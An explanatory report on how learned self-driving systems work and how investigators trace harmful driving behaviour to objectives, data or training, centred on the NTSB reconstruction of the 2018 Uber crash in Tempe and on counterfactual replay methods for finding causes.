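# Tracing harmful behaviour in self-driving systems to its source: objectives, data and training

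## How a learned driving system works and where faults enter

A self-driving system is a set of sensors, computers and software that steers, accelerates and brakes a road vehicle. The term covers two kinds of product. An automated driving system performs the whole driving task, at least within set conditions such as certain streets of one city. Driver assistance also steers and brakes, but a human driver remains responsible for watching the road. Both now depend heavily on machine learning. Engineers write part of the behaviour by hand, and the system learns the rest from recorded driving, labelled sensor data and practice in simulation.

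Crash investigators can hope to find a faulty line of code in conventional software, but in a learned system the fault may lie in millions of numerical parameters that nobody wrote. They then have to work out why training produced those values, which requires a rough understanding of the system and how engineers train it.

### One pedestrian, from sensor to brake

In an invented example, a car travels along a city street at 11 metres per second, about 40 km/h. Forty metres ahead and five metres to the right of the car's path, a woman steps off the kerb and walks left at 1.4 metres per second. The car needs about 3.6 seconds to cover the forty metres, and in that time she walks about five metres, so the car will hit her unless one of them changes speed or direction.

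The sensors first register a pedestrian as raw measurements. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes what each type of sensor contributes to the company's robotaxis. Lidar, which times reflected laser light, supplies three-dimensional shape. Cameras supply colour and the text of signs. Radar supplies speed and keeps working in heavy rain, fog or dust. At this point the computer has pixels, points and speed readings, but it has not yet identified a pedestrian in them.

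Perception turns the measurements into a list of objects. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes how this stage works in the classical pipeline: it detects and classifies objects, marks where the car can drive, and estimates the position and velocity of everything nearby. The list records the woman as a pedestrian 40 metres ahead and 5 metres to the right, moving left at 1.4 metres per second. In parallel, localization works out where the car is.

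Prediction takes that entry and produces possible futures, each with a probability. The software at Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, predicts about eight seconds ahead and updates its predictions every tenth of a second, according to an older account in The Robot Report. For the woman, the output might be an 85% chance that she keeps walking and a 15% chance that she stops to let the car pass.

The planner then chooses the car's own path and speed. Many planners use a cost function, a rule that gives each candidate path a penalty, and pick the path with the lowest one. Holding speed saves time but carries a large penalty for the likely collision. Swerving left also carries a large penalty if a van is coming the other way. Braking at about 1.7 metres per second squared, which passengers would barely notice, stops the car in 35 metres and adds only a small penalty for the few seconds lost.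 The planner outputs the braking path as a series of positions and speeds, and the control stage converts it into commands for steering, throttle and brakes.

Suppose the car does not brake for a pedestrian. A bystander would see the same thing whichever stage failed. Perception may have missed her or labelled her a plastic bag (in the fatal crash of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the software never classified the victim as a pedestrian). Prediction may have given her crossing a probability of only 5%. The cost function may have penalised delay too heavily, or the brake command may have gone out late. Errors also pass from one stage to the next, so a planner that works perfectly will still drive straight on if perception has labelled the pedestrian a plastic bag.

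### Modular and end-to-end designs

The pipeline above is modular: engineers build each stage separately, and each stage passes output that a person can read to the next. Agarwal (2026), General Motors' director of onboard autonomy, writes in *Compound AI* that such systems need relatively little data and that engineers can inspect and test each part separately. They do not extend well to new places and rare situations. The readable outputs are the main appeal for investigators, who can compare the log with the video to see which stage went wrong first.

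The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that a perception module can score well on detection metrics that have little to do with planning, and that a prediction module can produce forecasts the planner cannot use. The connection between two modules can therefore fail even when every module passes its own test.

Engineers train an end-to-end system as a single model, from sensor input to planned path or control commands. Ashok Elluswamy, who heads Tesla's driving software, described it in a post quoted by Teslarati: "The gradients flow all the way from controls to sensor inputs". The purest version has no list of objects to read, and Agarwal calls the result a black box that is hard to inspect and validate. Elluswamy told a conference that Tesla had used explicit modules because they were much easier to debug, but gave them up because human values proved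 so hard to put into code, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*.

In an interview quoted by Understanding AI, Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo pointed out that "end-to-end" describes a training strategy, and that a system can have modules and still be trained as a whole. An investigator who knows only that a car is "end-to-end" therefore can't tell whether it produces intermediate outputs worth reading.

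Developers' documents from 2025 and 2026 mostly describe deployed systems that mix end-to-end and modular design. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes two encoders. A fast one combines camera, lidar and radar data to detect objects, and a slower vision-language model interprets unusual scenes such as a burning vehicle. Both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's path. Training signals pass through the whole network, but it still outputs objects and road layouts that engineers can check. A separate onboard layer then verifies each path. Waymo calls this layer "AI-based" in its 2026 post but not in its 2025 post, so the layer may also contain learned parts.

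Zoox's system is closer to the classical layout. Zoox (2026) lists localization, perception, prediction, planning and control, plus a collision checker that has its own perception and can intervene against the main system's path.

Tesla is nearer the other end and offers both kinds of product. FSD (Supervised) is driver assistance. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) also lists robotaxi service without a safety driver in six metropolitan areas of Texas and Florida, and with one in the San Francisco Bay Area. Wayve sells an end-to-end system to carmakers and has also launched its own robotaxi in London, as The Information's *In London, Wayve Launched Its Own Robotaxi* reported.

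Suppliers mix the two approaches more openly. Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) describes dedicated models for sensing, planning and acting, alongside safety rules that engineers wrote by hand because the company sees no need for a network to learn them. NVIDIA pairs an end-to-end stack with a parallel "classical" safety stack in the driver assistance of the Mercedes-Benz CLA, which it announced for US roads in 2026. General Motors favours a similar blend, though Agarwal does not name a car that uses it.

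### How engineers train the model

Training starts from examples. Each one pairs an input, such as two seconds of sensor data, with the answer engineers want. For perception, the answer is a label, such as a box around the woman marked "pedestrian". For imitation learning, which trains a system to copy the recorded actions of expert drivers, the answer is what the driver did next.

A loss measures how far the model's outputs lie from those answers. A simple one for imitation is the average squared error:

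$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert f_\theta(x_i) - y_i \rVert^2$$

Here $x_i$ is the sensor input in example $i$, $y_i$ is the expert's action, $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the model's action, $\theta$ is the set of the model's adjustable parameters, and $N$ is the number of examples. If the expert braked at 1.7 metres per second squared and the model outputs 0.5, the error is 1.2 and its square is 1.44. The training program computes the gradient, which is how the loss would change with a small change in each parameter, and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this over a very large number of examples. In an end-to-end system, these adjustments include the layers that process pixels. When engineers train modules separately, each module has its own loss, and training on that loss changes only that module's parameters.

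The formula has no term for safety. With a million examples, failing to brake for one pedestrian adds about a millionth of 1.44 to the average, and small errors in lane position across many examples can easily add more. The formula weights every example equally unless engineers choose to give rare and dangerous cases more weight.

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, nearly always in simulation. A reward function scores what happens, and training looks for behaviour that maximises the expected total:

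$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

The reward at time step $t$ is $r_t$, and $\gamma$, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count a little less. The model no longer needs an expert to copy, but someone has to write a reward that captures what people want from a driver, which is harder than it sounds.

These are the two most prominent ways to train end-to-end driving models, according to *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026), and companies combine them. Tesla's *Q1 2026 Update* (2026) mentions an upgrade, aimed at rare cases, to the reinforcement learning stage behind version 14.3 of FSD (Supervised), but doesn't describe the reward. Waymo runs reinforcement learning in a simulator and uses another model, the Critic, to evaluate the driving. The Critic also flags poor driving on real roads, and Waymo then generates better alternatives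 as new training data. Waymo presents the Critic as protection against a driver "grading its own homework". That is a fair aim, but the driving model, the simulator and the Critic all derive from one underlying model and could share blind spots.

An open-loop test compares a driving system's outputs with recorded driving, and those outputs have no effect on what happens next. In a closed-loop test the system drives, in simulation or on the road, so its actions affect the situations it faces next. Suppose a model steers two centimetres too far right at every step. In the open-loop test each step begins from the human driver's position, so the error stays at two centimetres and the model scores very well. In the closed-loop test the errors add up, and after fifty steps the car is a metre off its line. Open-loop scores can also hide causal confusion, where a model relies on an input that accompanies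 the expert's action without causing it. Waymo compares open-loop simulation, in which the surrounding traffic never reacts, to stepping into a video replay.

### Three sources of harm, and the causes nobody trained

Harm can enter a learned driving system through its objective, its data or its learning procedure.

The objective is what engineers train or program the system to achieve, and it is wrong when the system can achieve it by driving dangerously. For example, a reward might add points for short journeys and smooth braking, and subtract points for collisions but not for near misses. A car trained on this reward may learn to pass a cyclist at thirty centimetres, and more training will then reinforce the behaviour.

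Data can be biased, when they leave out or under-represent situations that matter, or corrupted, when labels or recordings are accidentally or deliberately wrong. For example, if a fleet records only during a dry summer, its data might contain no open umbrellas, and on the first wet day the perception model might fail to recognise a person whose head and shoulders are hidden behind one.

A faulty learning procedure teaches something other than what engineers intended, even from a sensible objective and accurate data. For example, a model might learn only by copying skilled drivers who never leave the middle of the lane. If a gust then pushes the car toward the kerb, the model might keep heading that way because it has never practised recovering.

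This division follows a well-known earlier one. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) sorts machine learning accidents into three groups by where the process went wrong. In the first, the designer specified the wrong objective, so pursuing it does harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". A good test for the cyclist case is whether the harm would persist under those conditions. In the second, the objective is right but impractical to check often, so the system has to extrapolate from few judgements. In the third, the objective is right, but the data are poor or the model is too limited to learn the task. These groups match the three sources here only loosely, because the paper puts data and model together and covers only accidents, which excludes deliberately poisoned data.

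In practice, faults in data and training can be hard to separate. If simulated pedestrians always jump out of the way, a car may learn that it is safe to keep driving. Engineers could reasonably blame either the data or the training procedure. The label matters less than choosing a repair that fits the mechanism, which here means making simulated pedestrians sometimes keep walking.

Many causes of harmful behaviour do not involve learning. Engineers still write rules by hand, and a rule can be wrong or apply at the wrong moment. Maps go out of date, though Waymo treats its detailed maps as one more input beside the sensors, which should limit the harm from an outdated map. Sensors, computers and brakes can fail. People also make mistakes, including remote assistance staff, who advise driverless vehicles but do not steer them. Zoox includes human error and tool malfunction in remote assistance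 in its estimate of total crash risk.

Outsiders can seldom tell which of these they are looking at, because companies rarely disclose which parts of a system are learned. Wayve's published design diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system", but Understanding AI could find no details of how it works. Longer documents do not necessarily help. When Zoox published its safety framework in August 2026, Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) cautioned that publication does not prove a robotaxi safe and that the method is the company's own.

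Official filings can be just as ambiguous. Zoox reported a defect to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, in July 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) states that in certain situations the software may not detect and respond to heavy smoke, particularly at active emergency scenes. That description could fit several faults, each needing a different repair: too little smoke in the data set, labels that trained the model to ignore smoke, a cost function with no penalty for driving into poor visibility, or a hand-written filter that discards smoke as sensor noise.

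An investigator therefore starts by establishing what the vehicle detected, predicted and did from moment to moment. The next step is to test which fault affected the outcome, usually by rerunning the event with one thing changed, because a defect that made no difference does not explain the crash. The investigator then checks the reward or cost function for conflicting goals, searches the data for gaps, wrong labels and tampering, and finds out what the system actually learned from imitation training. After that, the investigator looks at the people involved, such as a safety driver who looked away or managers who knew that safety drivers do this. Repair comes last, because a patch can stop a recorded crash from recurring in the simulator without removing its cause from the car.

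## Reconstructing what the vehicle detected, predicted and did

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's experimental automated driving system was driving the car, a Volvo XC90, while an operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that looks for the causes of accidents and does not assign blame, investigated for twenty months. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2019) includes a moment-by-moment timeline of how the software classified the woman and where it predicted she would go, which outsiders seldom get to see.

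### The evidence and who holds it

Most of the information in that timeline came from Uber. The driving system had logged when it detected the woman, which labels and predicted paths it gave her, how fast the car was moving and what the car planned to do. Uber gave NTSB this data and, at NTSB's request, a playback of the sensor and vehicle data, which investigators used to build the timeline. The technical report behind the timeline, NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, lists a working group of three: an NTSB investigator, the chief of staff of Uber's self-driving division and an adviser from Volvo. Investigators can hardly avoid this arrangement, because they can make little sense of a developer's logs without its help. But it allows a company with a great deal to lose to take part in interpreting the main evidence.

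The NTSB could check part of the log against Volvo's modules. Production cars carry event data recorders, which save a few seconds of speed, braking and seat-belt data around an impact. The modules in this car held between 8 and 15 seconds of data, and the motion they recorded agreed with Uber's log. They did not record what Uber's software had perceived, so Uber's log is the only source for the labels and predicted paths.

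Video needs careful interpretation because it can misrepresent what a driver could have seen. The dashboard camera made the road look much darker than it was. In the recording, the woman appears out of the dark about two seconds before impact, and a viewer could easily conclude that no human driver would have seen her in time. Four nights after the crash, police drove the same car towards the spot under the same lighting, with an officer in dark clothes standing in for her. The officer at the wheel could see the stand-in from 637 feet (194 metres) away.

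Investigators also need to check interviews against records. The operator told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, which she used to log events for Uber's engineers, and that her own phone was in her purse. According to the tablet's data, she had not touched it for the last 19 minutes. Records that police obtained from video-streaming companies showed a television programme streaming to her account throughout the trip. NTSB calculated from the inward-facing camera's footage that she had looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down again about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it.

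An investigator also needs the exact software version, which in Tempe was 2018.071.3p1. Developers change their software often, so a rerun on a later version doesn't test the software that was driving the vehicle.

### What companies must report

NTSB investigates few crashes in this depth. For the rest, the main public record in the US comes from an order that NHTSA first issued in 2021. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It applies to 106 named companies, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). In that notice, from May 2026, the agency said it would keep the order in its current form, asked for approval to continue it for three more years and mentioned plans to make it a regulation.

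A company must report a crash on a public road if its system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, even if the software had handed control to a human by then. Companies have five days to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an air bag or involved a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a car. For automated driving systems, but not for driver assistance, the five-day deadline also applies if any vehicle needed towing. Operators of automated driving systems must also file monthly reports of lesser crashes if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if their vehicle hit something or was the only one involved. Companies do not have to report near misses, so the current order would not require Uber to report the Tempe incident if the car had stopped half a metre short of the woman.

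The reports are meant as an early warning, and NHTSA accepts unverified allegations. They do not include the fleet's mileage, so a reader cannot calculate a crash rate from them.

Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the software version, whether the vehicle was within its permitted operating conditions, and the written narrative. These are probably the three most useful fields for tracing a cause. Without the version, an outsider can't tell whether two similar crashes involved the same software or whether it was repaired between them. Without the operating conditions field, they can't tell whether a failure happened in weather the developer had ruled out or accepted.

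Tesla's robotaxi crash reports show what a written narrative adds to the basic facts. For most of a year Tesla was the only operator of automated driving systems to withhold every narrative, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*. It then released all 17, which covered July 2025 to March 2026. In one crash, the car had stopped and would not go on, so the safety monitor asked for help, and a remote operator took control and drove it over a kerb into a metal fence. A reader who knew only that the crash involved a metal fence, a speed of 8 mph and a minor injury would suspect that perception had missed the fence or that the planner had misjudged a turn. Another remote operator drove into a construction barricade in January 2026. In six of the 17 crashes, someone else hit the Tesla while it was standing still.

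Even a full narrative contains much less detail than a log. Tesla wrote that in a September 2025 crash, the car turned left into a car park and touched a metal chain. Perception may have missed the chain, or the planner may have misjudged the clearance, but Tesla's account doesn't include enough detail to tell. A company's replies to NHTSA's follow-up questions are more likely to include that detail, but they can be confidential too. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), Tesla asked NHTSA to withhold marked parts of its answers about eight reported crashes.

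### The last six seconds in Tempe

The Tempe car was travelling north in the right-hand lane at about 44 mph, just under the speed limit. The woman was crossing from its left, away from any crosswalk. She had to cross two left-turn lanes and the left through lane before reaching the car's lane. The table summarizes the NTSB's timeline.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path | Car's response |
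|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | Static | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the left through lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between left lane and static | None |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left through lane | None |
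| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static, partly in the car's path | Plans to steer around on the right |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path | Recognises an emergency, suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path | Sounds an alert, plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | | Operator takes the wheel |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

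The car slowed from 44.8 to 40.5 mph before the alert sounded because it planned to turn right at the next junction. In the speed column, this could be mistaken for a late response to the woman. The car did not respond to her until 1.5 seconds before impact, although its sensors had been detecting her for four seconds by then.

### The rules behind the timeline

The software predicted where an object would go from its tracking history (the positions where it had been so far) and a typical goal for objects with its label. The woman's label kept changing, and each time it did, the software discarded her tracking history and treated her as something that had just appeared.

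The first such loss came early. At 5.6 seconds before impact, the radar detected her and estimated her speed. At 5.2 seconds, the lidar picked her up as a new, unknown object with no history or speed, and the software's prediction became "static", which was less accurate than its prediction 0.4 seconds earlier.

The software had a separate rule for unknown objects, which it labelled "other". It assigned them no goal and assumed that they would stay where they were, so it ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. Each time it classified the woman as "other", it in effect predicted that she would stand still in the road.

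Even when a label lasted long enough for some history to build up, the prediction was wrong. The software usually assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along that lane, so it repeatedly predicted that the pedestrian would continue along the left through lane beside the car, when she was walking across that lane.

Even a correct label might not have been enough. The software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, so it could predict that one would cross only from observed movement, and only while the label stayed "pedestrian". Uber had prepared its operators for such crossings, though. They told NTSB that they routinely met people crossing in the middle of a block, and their training course used motorised dummies to rehearse it.

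The software may have recognised the danger at 1.2 seconds only because of a mistake. It had just relabelled the pedestrian a bicycle and predicted that the bicycle would be in the car's lane, which is consistent with the rule that bicycles travel along the lane they are in. If that rule produced the prediction, the software raised the alarm because it predicted a cyclist riding ahead of the car, and it still had not predicted that someone was crossing. NTSB does not explain why the software assigned this new bicycle a goal immediately, when it assigned the one at 2.6 seconds only "static".

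Uber's software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared (about 0.71 g), and it limited jerk, the rate at which braking changes, to 5 metres per second squared each second. If avoiding a collision required exceeding either limit, the software classed the situation as an emergency and began what Uber called action suppression. It held back braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, or while the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when suppression began.

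Uber introduced the delay because it feared false alarms. A test car that brakes violently for a hazard that isn't there can cause a crash, and other drivers had run into the back of Uber's test cars 25 times in eighteen months, though NTSB does not record how many of those crashes followed unnecessary braking. But by Uber's definition, an emergency already required more braking than the software would apply. Waiting a second could therefore help only if the hazard moved away or turned out to be false, and otherwise it made things worse.

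After the second was up, the software checked again whether braking within its limits could prevent the collision. If it could, the car braked up to those limits. If not, the car sounded an alert and slowed only gently, because the software never used maximum braking just to make a crash less severe.

The Volvo also had factory-fitted automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies thought the systems were incompatible because the systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands.

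### When braking had to begin

The logged speeds allow a rough check on whether the car could still have stopped. The calculation is simplified: it assumes that the brakes reach 7 metres per second squared instantly and so ignores the jerk limit. The distance a car needs to stop from speed $v$ at constant deceleration $a$ is

$$d_{\text{stop}} = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Adding up the logged speeds over time gives the distance that remained before the point of impact. At 1.5 seconds the car was doing 43.8 mph, or 19.6 metres per second, and had about 28.1 metres left. It needed 27.4 metres to stop. At 1.2 seconds it was doing 19.3 metres per second and had 22.3 metres left, but needed 26.6. (The same addition puts the car 76 metres away at 3.9 seconds, where NTSB gives 243 feet, or 74 metres, so the distances are good to a few per cent.)

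To stop in time, the vehicle had to start braking about 1.5 seconds before impact. At almost exactly that moment, the software instead planned to steer around what it had classified as a stationary "other" object. By the time the software detected an emergency, the vehicle could no longer stop within its braking limits.

Braking at 1.2 seconds could still have reduced the harm a good deal. The speed at impact would have been

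$$v_{\text{impact}} = \sqrt{19.3^2 - 2 \times 7 \times 22.3} \approx 7.8 \text{ metres per second}$$

or a little over 17 mph. The car actually hit her at 39 mph, with about five times as much energy. It would also have arrived nearly half a second later, in which time a person walking covers about 60 centimetres. She might have been struck by the car's edge, or conceivably not at all.

However, with jerk limited to 5 metres per second cubed, the brakes need 1.4 seconds to reach full permitted force, longer than the car had. Braking that began 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced the impact speed only to about 30 to 35 mph, and a full stop would have required braking from about 2.2 seconds. Accounts of the crash that mention only the one-second delay leave out that the car would still have hit her hard if the delay had been removed and nothing else changed.

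Police tests found that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, harder than its software allowed. Braking that hard from 1.2 seconds before impact would in theory have stopped the car about a metre and a half short of her, but a delay of less than a tenth of a second in the brakes would have used up that margin.

NTSB also calculated how long an attentive human would have had to respond. It put the latest time for full braking about two seconds before impact, which seems too early. The figure roughly matches the time to impact minus the 2.1 seconds the car needs to stop, but a car braking to a halt covers only about half the distance it would cover in the same time at a steady speed. Any error here understates the time the operator had, so it doesn't undermine NTSB's conclusion that a driver watching the road would probably have had time to avoid the woman or at least hit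 her at a lower speed.

### Objective, data, training or hand-written design

Engineers appear to have written most of the rules above, though the NTSB seldom says explicitly which parts of the software were learned.

| Failure or design choice | Likely source | What NTSB's account leaves unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Software never labelled the woman a pedestrian | Data, training or a hand-written rule | Which examples the classifier learned from, and whether it used the map |
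| Software dropped tracking history with each new label | Hand-written design | Why engineers chose this |
| Software treated "other" objects as static | Hand-written design | How often moving objects got this label |
| Pedestrians away from crosswalks had no goal | Hand-written design | Whether a learned model turned goals into paths |
| Software suppressed braking for one second | Objective, in a hand-written rule | How common false alarms were |
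| Software limited braking and did not brake hard to soften a crash | Objective, in hand-written rules | How Uber chose the limits |
| Volvo's emergency braking was off | Hand-written design | Little |

The two braking rows belong under objective because they reflect a choice to rank one goal above another. Somebody at Uber, rather than a training process, decided that avoiding unnecessary hard braking was worth a slower response to real danger, and trusted the operator to compensate. That was quite defensible for a prototype with an alert human at the wheel, so the decision is hard to judge without asking whether Uber had good reason to expect the operator to be alert.

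The first row matters most for a learned system, but the evidence on it is inconclusive. In one passage NTSB writes that the software never labelled her a pedestrian, or predicted her path correctly, because she was crossing away from a crosswalk. Elsewhere it writes that the software could identify pedestrians in such places and failed only to assign them the goal of crossing. The first account suggests that location affected the label itself. A hand-written filter could have caused this, or the classifier could have learned from its data that people in the road are nearly always on crosswalks. If the second account is right, she may simply have been hard to recognise because she was side-on behind a bicycle. Darkness may also have contributed. The driving system's own forward camera showed her only in the last two seconds, and every label after the first came from the lidar.

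These explanations need different fixes, and investigators could tell them apart with evidence missing from the NTSB's technical report: the classifier's list of inputs, its scores for each label at each moment, and a count of the people with bicycles in its training data. A simple shortage of jaywalkers seems unlikely because Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, but the report has no figures for how many of the people it passed were labelled or used in training.

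Still, the changing labels alone need not have been fatal. Perception systems often misclassify objects, and NTSB describes identifying objects as a challenge for any automated driving system. Even without a stable label for the woman, the software could have detected that something had been moving steadily to the right for several seconds. It failed to do so because it discarded her tracking history when the label changed.

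### The probable cause and Uber's changes

NTSB's formal finding on the cause of the Tempe crash, called the probable cause, was that the operator failed to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. NTSB also named contributing factors, including Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks, its ineffective oversight of operators and its lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. It traced all three to Uber's poor safety culture. The other contributing factors were the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

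NTSB did not include the software in the probable cause. It reasoned that an experimental system will fail, so safety depends on the layers of protection around it, and Uber had removed several. Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking and, about five months before the crash, had gone from two operators per car to one. Its supervisors also rarely looked at the videos from the inward-facing cameras. NTSB did criticise the software in its separate findings, in particular the failure to manage the software's known weakness with pedestrians in mid-block.

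This way of assigning causes is sensible for preventing deaths during testing, but it is less useful to an engineer who wants to know why the car behaved as it did. An attentive operator would probably have saved the woman's life, but the software would still have made the same errors.

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed nine months later, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. By then it had changed nearly every rule in the timeline. The software now kept an object's history when the label changed, and could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing mid-block. Uber removed action suppression, allowed emergency braking to reduce the impact of an unavoidable crash, and raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 metres per second cubed. It moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. It also put a second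 person back in each car, installed a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds, and set up a separate safety department.

Uber reported no rise in false alarms after removing the suppression. That is somewhat encouraging, but the company was now driving at 25 mph, where hazards develop more slowly and sudden braking is needed less often. The result is therefore weak evidence of what would have happened at 45 mph.

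Uber also ran the sensor data from the crash through software from September 2018. According to NTSB, Uber reported that this version recognised the woman as a pedestrian when she was 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. Uber also reported that the software predicted she would cross and began to brake more than 4 seconds before the impact. This version combined all the software changes described here with others that NTSB does not list, so the rerun cannot show which of them would have saved her.

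## Testing which fault made the difference

Uber reran the Tempe crash with many changes at once and reported that the car would have braked in time. To learn which fault had mattered, its engineers would have had to change one thing per run. This is the idea behind what lawyers call the but-for test, under which a fault caused a crash if the crash would not have happened without it.

### Replaying a crash with one thing changed

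Counterfactual replay applies the but-for test to a recorded crash. Engineers use the vehicle's log to rebuild the scene in a simulator, then run the same software version in it. The simulated car has to crash as the real one did, and do so repeatedly, because simulators and driving software can vary slightly from run to run. Otherwise, a later run may avoid the crash only by chance.

The engineers then pick one stage and replace its output with the correct output. In the earlier example of the woman stepping off the kerb, they would test perception by writing "pedestrian" and her true position into the object list at every time step, whatever the perception model produced. Prediction, planning and control run as usual on the corrected list. If the car now stops, the perception fault made the difference. If the car still hits her, the engineers restore the faulty perception output and correct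 the prediction output instead, then repeat this for each later stage.

The test is fairer if engineers replace the prediction with one that a good predictor could have made from the information available at that moment. If they use the path the woman actually took, the planner receives information that no predictor could have had, and a timely stop shows only that perfect foresight would have helped. Replaying the recorded paths of other road users can also distort the test, because a cyclist may ride into the back of a car that now brakes earlier than it really did.

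### When two faults were each enough

Suppose a car brakes hard only when its camera detector and its lidar detector both report a pedestrian, a rule meant to prevent false alarms. One evening, glare blinds the camera detector, a badly written filter deletes the pedestrian from the lidar data, and the car hits her. The engineers run four replays.

| Replay | Camera detector | Lidar detector | Result |
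|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | Misses her | Misses her | Car hits her |
| Camera output corrected | Detects her | Misses her | Car hits her |
| Lidar output corrected | Misses her | Detects her | Car hits her |
| Both corrected | Detects her | Detects her | Car stops |

An investigator who stopped after the third replay would clear both detectors. Philosophers call this pattern overdetermination, and the standard way of handling it comes from the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, describe an event as a set of variables linked by equations, so that an investigator can set one variable by hand and calculate what follows. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified their definition to three conditions. Some facts $X = x$ are a cause of an outcome $\varphi$ if:

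1. the facts and the outcome both occurred;
2. changing $X$ prevents the outcome, possibly while some other variables $W$ stay fixed at the values they actually had;
3. no smaller set of facts would do.

In symbols, the second condition is

$$\varphi_{X = x',\; W = w}(u) = 0$$

The left-hand side is 1 if the outcome still occurs in the background circumstances $u$ after the investigator changes $X$ to $x'$ and holds $W$ at its actual values $w$, and 0 otherwise. If $X$ is a single variable and $W$ is empty, this is the but-for test.

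Neither detector's miss meets the second condition alone, but the two together do. The pair is therefore the cause, and each miss is what Halpern calls part of a cause. He treats a forest fire the same way when lightning and an arsonist's match would each have started it alone. Under earlier versions of the definition, each is a cause by itself. The difference matters little to an engineer, because both defects need repair either way.

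In a different version of the crash, perception labels the woman a plastic bag, and a brake defect delays every braking command by two seconds. The four replays give the same results as before. The car brakes too late if only the label is corrected, and never tries to brake if only the brakes are corrected. But in the actual crash the brake defect had no effect, because the car never issued a braking command. Halpern illustrates this pattern, called preemption, with two children who throw rocks at a bottle, one of whom hits it first.

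His definition distinguishes the two faults by holding a fact about the actual crash fixed. The brakes did not respond late in that crash, because they received no command. If that fact is held fixed and the label is corrected, the car stops, so the wrong label is a cause by itself. Holding a fact of this kind fixed never makes the brake defect a cause, or even part of one. This can't be established from the replays alone, because their outcomes are identical in both stories. The investigator has to check the log to see whether a braking command was ever sent.

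The verdict also depends on which variables the investigator includes in the model, as Halpern and Pearl acknowledge. Without a variable for late braking, the brake defect becomes part of the cause again. Testing combinations of faults also takes many replays. Ten suspected faults need ten replays to test individually, another 45 to test in pairs, and over a thousand in total to test every combination.

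The same problem arises when we try to find out which road user a car was reacting to. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (2026) describes a scene with two objects that each force the car to stop, so removing only one wouldn't change the car's behaviour. The paper's method instead starts with an empty road and adds one object at a time. This works for that scene, but it would presumably miss a parked van that matters only because it hides a child.

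### Automating the search

A real driving system has far more than ten possible causes to test. Baidu's open-source Apollo system has 1,114 adjustable settings, and nearly all of its modules run in every scene. Researchers have therefore been trying to automate the search since about 2024.

*ACAV* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that analyses crash recordings without rerunning the crashes. It discards the parts of each recording unrelated to the crash, about 62% on average, and checks the rest against rules from California's driver handbook and traffic laws. It then lists events that look causal, such as a wrong predicted path or an unsafe decision to overtake. The tool found causal events in 103 of 110 simulated Apollo crashes (93.64%), but the true causes of these crashes weren't known, so this figure doesn't measure accuracy. It also reported "vehicle out-of-control"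 103 times, so it may have attached that label to every crash it could explain. Sun and colleagues ran a better test on 1,206 crashes from copies of Apollo in which they had planted faults. ACAV correctly identified causal events in 96.44% of the crashes caused by prediction errors and 85.73% of those caused by planning errors.

In *ROCAS*, Feng, Ye and colleagues (2024) rerun the crash. Their tool first moves, slows or removes a road user to find the smallest change to the scene that prevents the crash. It then compares the messages between modules in the crash run and the safe run to find which module diverged first. Finally, it restores the original scene and searches that module's settings for the smallest change that prevents the crash.

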